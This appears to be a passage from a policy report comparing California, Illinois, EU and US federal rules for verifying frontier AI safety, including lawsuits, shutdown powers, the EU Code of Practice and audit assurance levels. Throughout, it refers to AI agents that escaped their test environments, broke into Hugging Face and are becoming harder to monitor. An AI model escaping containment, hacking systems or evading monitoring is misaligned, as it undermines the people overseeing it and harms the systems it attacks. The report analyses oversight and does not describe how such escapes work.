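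The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers unlawful, but SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. A public nuisance claim also doesn't require proof that OpenAI departed from its own framework, so the state can argue that the company's precautions were inadequate even if it kept every promise.

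The deception claim is much closer to SB 53, since both concern a gap between what a company tells the public and what it does. California's unfair competition law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could try to use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. Even then, the court would decide the claim under the older law, and the case would not test SB 53's own penalties.

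Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the accusation is true, it shows a practical limit of a disclosure law, because officials who rely on the company for evidence need a quick way to get it when the company won't cooperate.

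### A proposal for state standards

On 18 November, two days after Bonta filed the suit, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would go well beyond disclosure. The state's Government Operations Agency produced the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Hadfield was one of the four experts on Newsom's panel, and parts of the plan resemble her earlier proposal.

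The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency that large developers would have to meet throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed outside organisations would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would address SB 53's main weakness, because a company could no longer comply simply by following its own lax framework. But someone would still have to write the standards. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would refer to national and international standards, and the existing ones contain few technical limits that fit frontier AI.

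Officials could also order a company to shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect before court review, but the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate afterwards.

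The state could order a shutdown before a judge acts because an AI agent can do a lot of damage in the hours it might take to get a hearing. Companies would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down, which is a useful test even if the state never issues an order. The power would work best on models that run on a developer's own servers, and it couldn't bring back a copy of the weights that a thief had already taken abroad.

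Another recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which closely follows the governor's announcement, describes a power to cap the development and use of such systems. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praised the report, called the recommendation a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Under either version, regulators would have to decide how much automation is too much. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. This would provide some evidence, but it wouldn't show how much of the work humans still direct.

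The other proposals include faster incident reports and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. None of the recommendations is binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January. Newsom's office collected the supportive statements quoted in the first reactions, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition the bills will meet.

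### What Congress could override

Congress can replace state rules with federal ones, which lawyers call pre-emption. A clause in SB 53 states that the law doesn't apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. A White House proposal can't pre-empt state law by itself.

On 20 March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the recommendations contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards. If Congress had adopted them unchanged, companies could have kept their voluntary policies, but states probably could no longer have required them to follow a published framework. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported.

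A "national standard" could mean either a federal ceiling or a federal floor. Under a ceiling, states can't demand more than Congress does, so Illinois would lose its audit rule if Congress required frameworks but no audits. Under a floor, Congress sets a minimum and states can go further, so Illinois could keep its audits and California could add a shutdown power.

Representative Lori Trahan's planned changes to the FRONTIER Act would make it a federal minimum that states could exceed. This is much more favourable to the states than the White House proposal, but she was still revising the bill at the start of December. Companies preparing for 2027 have to plan for the state laws as they stand.

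A developer could also comply with Illinois's SB 315 by following designated federal rules, even if Congress does not override the state law. The state's emergency agency must designate federal rules that are substantially equivalent to SB 315 or stricter, provided they include independent audits. California and New York offer a similar option only for incident reporting, so a developer using it there would still have to publish and follow its framework under state law.

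## How the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice check safety measures

Unlike SB 53, the EU's AI Act sets duties that apply regardless of what a company has written in its own framework, so the European Commission can ask whether the company's promises were good enough.

### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 of the Act gives four duties to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

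The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act has no revenue test, so a laboratory with no revenue would still have to meet its duties for the first such model it put on the EU market.

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how well a misuse filter must work. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Its chairs, independent experts appointed by the Commission, describe it in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu as one way to comply with the systemic-risk duties.

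Companies that sign and follow the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). When the AI Office asks how a signatory meets Article 55, the company can point to steps the Commission has already accepted as adequate. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't protect a company that ignores the Code.

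A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same four duties and must show that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". It could, for example, compare its own measures with the Code's and explain why each difference leaves the public just as safe. The AI Office will probably also ask it more questions, since the Office will know less about its methods.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, as Soares reported. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency rules. Meta did not sign the Code.

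### One model's path through the Code

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model that is unusually good at writing software. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations.

The company then needs a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess risks, which results it will accept, what safeguards it will apply and who is responsible. It must review the framework at least once a year. During training, the company runs quick tests on the model at points it has chosen beforehand, such as after a certain amount of computing.

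Signatories must do a full assessment before release, starting by identifying risks. They all have to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, so it has to cover manipulation elsewhere to follow the Code. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and SaferAI found companies' published frameworks weakest in this area.

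For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen and gathers evidence about how likely and how severe it would be. In the cyber case, it might study past ransomware attacks, test whether the model can write working exploits, and estimate how much more often criminals would succeed with its help. This approach is closer to ISO's idea of risk than most company frameworks are. But the company can give its estimate in words, such as "unlikely but severe", without a number. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often calls for measures that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

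The company compares the result with its acceptance criteria. For the four mandatory risks, these criteria are measurable tiers based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also leave a margin for error. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Anthropic's policy no longer contains a general commitment to pause, but Anthropic still has a version of that commitment as a signatory to the Code. However, each company sets its own tiers and makes the first judgement about whether its model is within them.

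If the risks are too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. Safeguards include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and giving users access in stages. To guard against theft, the company states which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing, and chooses protections to match.

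The company sets out its whole safety argument in a Model Report, which must reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The full report can be up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released, so its staff may be reading it after the public has started using the model.

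Independent evaluators also have to test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The company doesn't need them if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the full process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

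Both exceptions have sensible uses. Few people can test whether a model could help create novel biological weapons, and examining every small variant would waste their time. But the first exception works only if the original assessment was right. The second gives a company little reason to help more evaluators become qualified, although the company must show that it looked for qualified ones.

After release, the company must update the Model Report if something seriously undermines the report's argument, such as a new way around the filters. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. If a planned change requires a new assessment, the company must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

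METR (2025) turned these requirements into an example framework that any developer can copy. METR's later *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) also draws on California's SB 53. A company could therefore try to satisfy both laws with one document, though it would still have to check where the laws define harm differently.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the chapter requires a company to assign responsibility for systemic risk. On 28 October 2026, the Commission published a legal analysis of this commitment, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a checklist for companies. The framework has to describe how the company assigns four responsibilities:

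- Oversight means supervising how the company manages risk, for example through a committee of the board.
- Ownership belongs to the managers whose work creates the risk. The head of research might own the risk from a new training run.
- Support and monitoring means helping those managers and checking on them, as a chief risk officer would.
- Assurance is an independent check, for the board, that all this works. A head of internal audit could provide it with help from outside.

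In the case of the misuse filter that Anthropic left off its contractors' traffic, the manager in charge of that traffic would own the risk. A risk officer should notice that the filter was off, and an internal auditor should find out why nobody had noticed. The board committee would then make sure that both the filter and the process were fixed. If one executive did all these jobs, a problem that executive overlooked could get past every check.

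In the Code's example arrangement, the executive responsible for support and monitoring doesn't also run research or product development. If OpenAI's vice president of research and safety also held that role, her position would be hard to reconcile with this arrangement, but OpenAI may have given the role to someone else. The AI Office can check OpenAI's framework to see who holds it.

Commitment 8 also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. Culture is harder for an auditor to check than staff numbers or computing hours, though the unanswered warnings from two OpenAI employees before the Hugging Face break-in would be relevant evidence. The Commission focuses its analysis on the four responsibilities because it considers their meaning the least clear part of the commitment, and it also draws on practice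 in other safety-critical industries.

### What the public can read

In California, a large developer has to publish its framework and explain any redactions, while in the EU the fullest documents go to the regulator. According to the European Commission, companies send notifications and certain other documents through EU SEND, a system for confidential files.

| Material | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
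|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | The full text | A summary, if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | The full text and its updates | A summary, on the same condition |
| Reports by outside evaluators | Copies, where available, with the Model Report | Whatever the company or the evaluator publishes |
| Answers to formal requests | The full answers | Whatever the Commission announces |

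Companies can leave out of the summaries anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. This confidentiality lets a company describe a weak point in its filters to the AI Office without telling attackers about it. But it also means outsiders can't easily tell whether the AI Office has accepted a poor argument. Mistral AI signed the Code but was missing from METR's December 2025 list of companies with published safety policies. If Mistral has a framework, it may be one that the AI Office can read but no independent researcher has seen.

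### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The European Commission plans to start with technical compliance dialogues, which it calls "a first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers where those talks aren't enough.

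Under the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the company's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through the ordinary software interface or deeper access, including to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, can prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office to a risk. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, models becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself.

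According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments, which would let officials check a company's results themselves. The Commission would still need people skilled at elicitation.

If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can order safeguards. Before doing so, it can discuss the problem with the company and make the company's offer to fix it legally binding. Draft procedural rules would also allow urgent interim measures during a case that might lead to a fine, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. In some cases, the Commission could then act before it had proved a breach.

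Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint with the AI Office if they believe the model's provider has broken the rules. The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests, so the 29 August date in the law-firm article on Mondaq can't be when they were sent. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcement by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des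 informations* (2026) reports that she published it on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

Companies probably had to answer, although each document was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. For certain AI systems, Mondaq explains, a company may ignore a "simple" request but can be fined if it replies and misleads the AI Office. These requests, however, went to providers of general-purpose models, to which Article 91 applies. Under that article, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Before August, Virkkunen also told a member of the European Parliament that such requests would become mandatory, Agence Europe reported.

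According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen told journalists that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 others received questions about copyright and training data. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies in China.

The safety questions covered model security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. According to Nemko Digital, a compliance consultancy, the AI Office asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access outside evaluators get, and what happens to their recommendations. The last question matters because a company can hire an excellent evaluator and then ignore the findings. The AI Office also enclosed guidance on how outsiders should evaluate models.

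OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) repeats the Euronews account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without having verified it.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By 9 November, the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com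 IA* (2026).

Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A request for information can't tell the Commission what an agent did if the company never recorded it.

These requests come before an investigation in the narrower legal sense, though some news outlets called them one. Virkkunen said in November that investigations were possible, and later that month the Commission was still gathering information. It had not publicly found that either company had broken the Act.

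### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in coverage of the case argue that this exemption means the Act does not cover the incidents.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official read the Act differently. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

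The exemption makes most sense for work that stays in the laboratory. It explicitly does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. These points support the Commission's case, but a court could find that an accidental escape isn't a real-world test and that nobody had placed the model on the market. The Commission's case would be stronger if one of the models behind an agent was already on sale in the EU.

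Even if the Commission wins that argument, officials would gain authority over a test only after the containment had failed, when they would have preferred to inspect it beforehand. The Code partly makes up for this because signatories promise to manage systemic risk during development too, but Meta has not made that promise.

### Comparing the penalties

For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Here is a hypothetical comparison for a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion:

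| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation |
| Amount | $600 million | $1 million for one violation |
| Violations needed to reach $600 million | Not applicable | 600 |

A one-in-600 chance of the maximum European fine would have the same expected cost to the company as the certainty of one maximum penalty in California. Even an unlikely European fine could therefore matter more to its finance department than a Californian one. The actual fine could be far below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

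The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Even a laboratory with no sales could be fined that much, though the sum is modest for a company that has raised billions.

A large European fine for inadequate safety measures looks unlikely in the near future. The AI Office prefers talks, it was still reading answers in November, and OpenAI or Anthropic could go to court to challenge its authority over testing. It also has few staff for the job. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before its powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

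A fine for a missing or misleading answer to the AI Office seems more plausible than one for an inadequate risk assessment. The office would have to win an argument about unsettled science to show that an assessment was inadequate, but it could show that an answer was false just by comparing it with the company's records, once it had them.

American pressure is another obstacle. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. The fine shows that the Commission will penalise a large American company, but it had much more experience to draw on under that law than it has with AI.

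SB 53's fines are easier for a company to absorb than the AI Act's, and Bonta's suit against OpenAI doesn't rely on them. In both California and the EU, an order to fix a safeguard seems more likely to affect a company's conduct than a fine. The Commission can issue such an order without going to court, and could most easily start by enforcing a promise the company has already made.

### Objections from industry and calls for early enforcement

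Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but worried that the rules might slow the release of new models in Europe or expose trade secrets. xAI supported the safety chapter but objected to other parts, especially those on copyright.

On external evaluation, Meta's complaint is partly justified. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't mention outside evaluators. The Code adds them, and Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act requires companies to have outside experts test very capable models. If officials treat every measure in the Code as a legal requirement, companies that don't sign it will have little room to show that another method works. But a company that tests its own model and asks everyone to trust the result would struggle to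 show that this is an adequate alternative.

Companies have more reason to worry about delay than about trade secrets. They send the detailed material to the AI Office in confidence, but careful outside tests take weeks, and competitors may release a new model in that time. Still, the Code doesn't require approval before release, and its exceptions spare companies from repeating the outside tests for every similar model.

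Before August, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind it, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's silence after the Hugging Face break-in.

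In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with the remaining steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for public staff who can verify claims about computing power and test results.

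If the Commission fines a company early on over an incident during testing and then loses in court, it could be left for years with a narrower power than it had claimed. It could lower that risk by starting with evaluations of models already on the EU market, which the testing exemption doesn't cover. Evaluations would also give officials their own results to compare with the company's Model Report, which further rounds of questions can't do.

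## What outside evaluators and auditors can verify

Outsiders other than regulators can also check a company's safety claims. Government institutes and private organisations already test models and review risk assessments, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. People often call all of these checks "auditing", but a good result means something different for each.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

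Suppose a company says its model is safe to release because a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons. A tester sends the model such requests and counts how many get through. A reviewer reads the company's risk assessment and judges whether the evidence supports its conclusion. An auditor checks whether the company did what its policy requires, for example whether managers saw the test results before they approved the release. The model could pass the test even though no manager looked at the results, and an auditor could confirm that everyone followed the policy for a model whose filter is easy to get past.

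Testing is the most common of these services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Most evaluators get the same access as an ordinary user. In a few projects, government institutes have also been able to read a model's written reasoning and the company's internal documents.

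The public rarely learns the terms of outside evaluations because the contracts are usually confidential. The developer strongly influences when the testing happens, what it covers and what the evaluator can publish. A system card may mention an outside evaluator without naming it or describing its methods. Readers then can't tell how long the evaluator had to run its tests or whether it could have published a bad result.

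The best-documented reviews are METR's of Anthropic's risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues count the first, of the company's 2025 sabotage report, among the earliest audits, even counting limited ones. In 2026 METR had much more access, including 11 weeks with Anthropic's research and, for its November review, a private version of the August Risk Report. METR published its doubts about whether Anthropic's models were still below a threshold, which gives readers some reason to believe its points of agreement with the company.

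There is no equally good example of an audit that checks whether a company follows its whole policy. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. METR's November review comes closest, because it checked how Anthropic had applied one of its own thresholds. But a company can apply one threshold correctly and still neglect its security or skip a step before a release.

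### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give readers. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations, such as METR and UL Solutions, that test or certify products and could gain business if companies adopted the proposal.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
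|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its software interface, with filters on and off; some internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Several months or more | One or more systems in greater depth; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
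| AAL-3: high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including model weights and training data | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the chips, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

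The cost estimates are loose, and one real case suggests that some may be too low. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. That amount excludes staff pay but is already within the estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 are good for finding mistakes. An AAL-1 auditor might notice that a model can write working attack code, or that a company's documents contradict its policy. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's tests, which could reveal that it had reported only the favourable results. Neither would be likely to catch a company that was deliberately hiding something. AAL-3 should catch most attempts at concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to convince even someone who assumes the company will cheat.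 Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to checking compliance with an arms-control treaty.

Higher levels also cover more of the company. An audit can be right about one system but misleading about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". For example, the public chatbot may be well protected while an internal version has far more permissions, or the company may protect customer accounts well but model weights badly. An audit also goes out of date when an engineer loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the paper recommends that findings expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

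The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to its readiness table, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. In January 2026, AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

An AAL-3 auditor must be able to confirm that the company has no large undisclosed training runs. This would require adding up the computation done by the company's chips and comparing it with what the company has declared, which nobody can yet do reliably. The auditor also needs to examine the model's weights without creating a new way to steal them. OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and AISI to test software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

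AAL-4 would also require proof that no one has tampered with the chips, and auditors might have to destroy some of them to check. Several independent teams would need access to the whole company. Researchers are still developing the necessary tools.

### One claim at each level

A company might claim that its filter is active on every public route to the model. Those routes might include the company's own app, its developer interface, and cloud services that resell the model.

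At AAL-1, the company gives the auditor a list of routes, and the auditor tests each one with requests that the filter should block. The model may refuse these requests without any help from the filter, so the auditor also sends them with the filter switched off and looks for a difference. If there is a difference on every route, the auditor can say that the filter was active on the listed routes during the test, but the list could be incomplete.

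An AAL-2 auditor would also examine records of how the company routes traffic, ask engineers how they open a new route, and check that the tested model is the one customers use. The company may run too many versions for the auditor to check them all. If it runs 40 versions for different customers and one lacks the filter, an auditor who checks 10 at random has a 25% chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check 38.

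At AAL-3, continuous monitoring could alert the auditor whenever someone opened a route without the filter. The auditor could also compare the computing power spent on answering requests with the traffic on the known routes, since a large unexplained surplus might come from a route missing from the list. At AAL-4, even employees who falsified the traffic records should be unable to hide a route, because the chips would provide separate evidence of what had run on them.

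An audit of this claim would still have missed a real failure. Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off its contractors' traffic for eleven months, but that traffic wasn't public, so an auditor could have confirmed the claim at any level during that time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope when they notice a problem, and this failure is a good reason to let them. The claim also covers only whether the filter is *active*. Auditors would need attack tests to find out whether it blocks enough of the dangerous requests.

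### What Illinois will require

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The audit adds independent verification to the documents that developers write about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a significant new requirement.

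The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to judge whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks and transparency. Compliance includes following its own framework and not making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. If the company had publicly made the claim about its filter, the auditor would have good reason to check it. Mondaq (2026) describes the audits as examining the models' risks and safeguards, but the law gives the auditor no explicit duty to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

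The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including full versions of anything the company published with redactions. The law doesn't specify whether those materials include the model itself, set a minimum length for the audit, or require staff interviews. A cautious auditor might do something close to AAL-2, while another might spend two weeks reading documents and argue that this was enough. The law refers both to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

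The report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, the company's reasons for them and how it could do better. It must also assess the company's internal controls, explain the auditor's methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

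State officials can ask for access to the report, but they also get a redacted copy, because the company may withhold any passages that the law lets it redact. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some, but it doesn't give them a clear right to obtain one. If the auditor found a serious security weakness, the company could have a legitimate reason to hide the details from the public and end up hiding them from the regulator as well. The Attorney General could presumably get the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to bring one.

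Mondaq reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. An Illinois auditor would presumably check this document rather than the Preparedness Framework.

### How California will register auditors

California has created rules for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one, which is almost the reverse of Illinois's approach. Governor Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026.

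SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risk. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish, by 1 January 2028, criteria for recognising them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Each recognised organisation will report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

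The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. Developers therefore have mostly commercial reasons to get one, though an audit may also help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out certain AI audits in California without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer a case to the Attorney General.

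Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The digest of the final version doesn't mention this waiting period, although it does prohibit relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. The waiting period would have been worth keeping, because an auditor who hopes to work for a company has a reason to be lenient with it.

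Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, but California has until 1 January that year to finish its criteria for verification organisations, and its register may not open until 2029. Companies in Illinois may therefore have to choose their first auditors without an official list to guide them.

### Voluntary checks at the federal level

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to let the federal government examine their most advanced models before release. The order encourages them to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government can use that time to look for national security risks, but taking part is voluntary, as Newsday (2026) reported. Under the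 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides how much training compute brings a model within the scheme.

The detailed framework for these checks was still confidential on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The government has good reason to keep some test results secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know which kinds of model it examines or what happens when it finds a problem. Until the government publishes at least that much, outsiders have little basis for treating its tests as evidence that a model is safe.

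On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the one-page document commits the companies to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and prevents them from hacking into other systems.
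- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders.

This structure is sensible because an outside auditor may find a broken monitor that the internal team overlooks, and can tell directors who don't report to the managers responsible. But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the Accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or set a single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves.

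The Accord also doesn't specify who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do this work. Her objection still holds, because anyone can check that the Accord contains no such rules. She also warns against letting a firm audit controls that it helped design.

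Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An evaluator who is there every week could notice things that a visitor with a fixed list of documents would miss, such as a monitor that staff keep switching off to save time. But the evaluator might come to depend on the company's goodwill for access, or start to see its habits as normal. The terms of the arrangement are therefore very important, especially who can end it and whether the evaluator may publish without permission.

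Public evidence that companies have carried out these promises is limited. The clearest step came on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, but it is not yet known what the assessors will be able to find or publish. The Accord's signatories have produced little that outsiders could use to judge whether the other layers are in place.

The companies' plan to write standards together also has a legal problem. Plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development, and the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the Accord's regular meetings could raise similar concerns. A public body could avoid most of this problem by writing the standards itself. Congress has considered independent checks in bills such as the FRONTIER Act, but none has become law.

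### The company pays its own auditor

An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Financial auditing has the same weakness. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients.

Even a well-intentioned auditor can end up depending on the company it audits. OpenAI gave METR free model access for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR may have had no practical alternative, and it still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But an investigator who relies on a company for both budget and tools is in a weak position if the company objects to a finding.

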